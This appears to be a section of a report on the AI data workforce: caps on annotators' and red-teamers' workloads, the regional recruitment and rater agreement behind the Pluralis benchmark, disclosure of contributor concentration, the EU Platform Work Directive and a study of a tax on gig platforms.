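These figures apply to estimates of average opinion. A reward model also has to learn from many different prompts, which is a reason to buy more judgements in total. The calculation assumes that newcomers work as well as experienced annotators. If people need 20 judgements to learn the rules, a cap of 34 means that more than half of the data comes from people who are still learning. Caps should be looser for specialists, because they cost more to vet. At $1,000 per person and $5 per judgement, the best number of judgements per person rises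 to about 62.

Workers bear some of the cost too. At three minutes each, 800 judgements take a full working week, while 34 take less than two hours. Strict caps could make it impossible to earn a living from the work unless the vendor moves people between projects. If the vendor doesn't pay for training, more people have to train for free.

Adding people makes secrets harder to keep. If each person independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking confidential material, the chance of at least one leak would be 5% with 50 people, 33% with 400 and 86% with 2,000. A developer could reduce the damage by using answers from models it has already released. Caps are also easy to evade, because someone can open a second account or join another vendor on the same project.

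### Why caps suit preferences better than rare faults

After 800 judgements, another from the same annotator mostly repeats an opinion the developer already has, whereas a red-teamer who has learned from 800 failed attempts may succeed for the first time on the next one.

A cap of 100 attempts per person would have limited the 464 people in Gray Swan's 2026 competition to 46,400 attempts instead of 271,588. At the same success rate, they would have found at most about 1,480 successful attacks instead of 8,648. Many of the lost attacks would have been near-copies, but the most widely effective ones might also have been lost.

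Strict caps are especially harmful when few people have the necessary skill. If only three virologists are available and each may do no more than 5% of the virology tasks, 85% of those tasks go undone or go to people who know less.

Red-teaming organisers would do better to reserve part of the budget for new people and let specialists who are making progress continue. This costs more, but it adds new ideas. To estimate a success rate, organisers can limit each person's weight in the average instead of the number of attempts they make.

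### Quotas and regional partners: the case of Pluralis

Caps don't spread work between countries. Quotas by country or language can, but each additional country needs suitable recruiters, translators and reviewers.

Pluralis, a benchmark of culturally sensitive prompts released in July 2026, relied on regional partners. Parrish and colleagues report that vendors recruited prompt writers in India and Singapore, while volunteer research teams wrote the prompts in South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Local teams based the prompts on their own laws and customs rather than translating an American test. Native speakers then translated the English prompts by hand.

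People who rated the models' answers for a vendor had to be adults with relevant work experience who were fluent in English and the target language. Partners in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh recruited volunteers. The information about raters differed between the other countries:

| Group | Raters | Source of information | Traits reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 12 | Vendor's records | Age, gender, religion, location |
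| Singapore | 15 | Voluntary survey | Age, gender, location |
| South Korea, English prompts | 9 | Voluntary survey | Age, gender, location |
| South Korea, Korean prompts | 9 | Research partner | Age, gender, location, occupation |

Only 34 of 107 contributors replied to the anonymous survey. The vendor in Singapore didn't collect raters' religion, which makes the results harder to interpret because religion could affect whether a rater notices a religious taboo. Raters in Singapore and Bangladesh agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.91), while those in India, Pakistan and Taiwan agreed much less (0.35 to 0.65). The questions in Singapore may have been clearer, or the raters may have been more alike. Parrish and colleagues also warn that the procedures for combining ratings differed between countries.

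Regional partners can also concentrate the work in a narrow group. All nine raters of the Korean-language answers were co-authors of the paper, and eight were graduate students. They knew the language and culture well, but a group recruited through universities in Seoul and Daejeon leaves out most kinds of Korean people.

Giving local teams freedom also made the benchmark less uniform. The Korean team added polite, casual and rewritten versions of its prompts because it thought these would reveal problems better. Singapore's team covered more types of hazard and supplied 3,000 of the 6,448 prompts. The Herfindahl index of concentration across the six countries is 0.28, the same as if about 3.6 countries had contributed equally. Parrish and colleagues weighted the overall scores so that Singapore wouldn't dominate them. The weighting corrects the average but doesn't make up for the shortage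 of prompts from Pakistan, which supplied only 400.

### Publishing contributor counts and top shares

Developers could disclose concentration without naming anyone. For each dataset or evaluation, they could publish:

- the number of contributors and their countries of residence;
- the share of judgements or attempts made by the busiest ten and 50 people;
- the Herfindahl index across people and across countries;
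- any limit on how much one person could do.

Pluralis had four raters for each language group in India and three ratings per answer. If raters worked only in their own group, each judged three-quarters of that group's answers on average. The number of ratings alone would not show this dependence on four people.

Publishing totals by country would mainly require matching records between vendors and protecting privacy. If a project has only one annotator in Estonia, publishing that country's total could reveal how much that person worked. Vendors could combine countries with fewer than five contributors. Publishing broad ranges instead of exact figures would also reveal less to rivals.

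Disclosure would let customers see whether a vendor had kept a promise to use more people or recruit from more countries, but it wouldn't spread the work by itself. Developers could make concentration look lower by counting one person's accounts as separate workers, so auditors would need access to the underlying records.

### Which data workers labour law reaches

The ILO's 2026 convention could cover many data workers, but only in countries that ratify it. It doesn't protect a data worker in Kenya just because a client's country has ratified it.

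The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. The directive can therefore cover a labeller in Madrid who works through an American platform, but not one in Madagascar who works for a French client. It would probably not cover an outsourcing firm whose human supervisors assign all the work without automated monitoring or decisions, though ordinary employment law still protects the firm's employees.

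The directive requires rules for deciding whether a platform worker is an employee or self-employed. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers also get the right to receive information about automated systems, to have a human review important decisions, and to contest those decisions. These rights could help an annotator whose account a vendor suspends without explanation, but they don't require the vendor to share work among more people.

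Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the required laws by the day before the deadline, and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating them.

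Platforms will also have to declare work in the country where people do it. This could give authorities some of the missing figures on where data workers live, although governments may not publish the declarations. Stricter rules might also lead vendors to recruit outside the EU for tasks that people can do anywhere, but vendors would have less choice when they need Estonian speakers or experts in Italian law.

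### Could regulation reduce the amount of work?

Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, used about 170,000 hourly job posts from 2008 to 2010 to estimate how much clients and workers gain from a marketplace. Hired workers earned an average of $1.97 an hour more than the lowest pay they would accept, and clients gained $2.27, so workers received 46% of the total gain. But only 8% of applicants found a job in those 30 months, and hired workers in the United States and Britain gained more per hour than those elsewhere.

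The researchers then simulated a 10% tax on clients, similar to an employer's payroll tax. Workers' total gains fell by 59%, or by 37% if the government returned the revenue to them. Clients filled fewer of the jobs they posted, and experienced clients posted 67% fewer jobs. The harm to workers depends heavily on how many clients leave, because workers would have gained 12% after the refund if higher prices hadn't directly discouraged clients from posting again.

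This result may differ for AI training. Most job posts on the marketplace never led to a hire, so clients often managed without one. A developer that needs doctors to check medical answers has fewer alternatives, though it can use an AI model for some simpler judgements. The simulated tax also differs from the EU directive, whose cost will depend partly on how many workers count as employees.

Because only four European countries met the deadline, researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing changes in vendors' recruitment there with changes in similar countries that missed it. They would need figures from before the new laws took effect, and vendors hold most of those.
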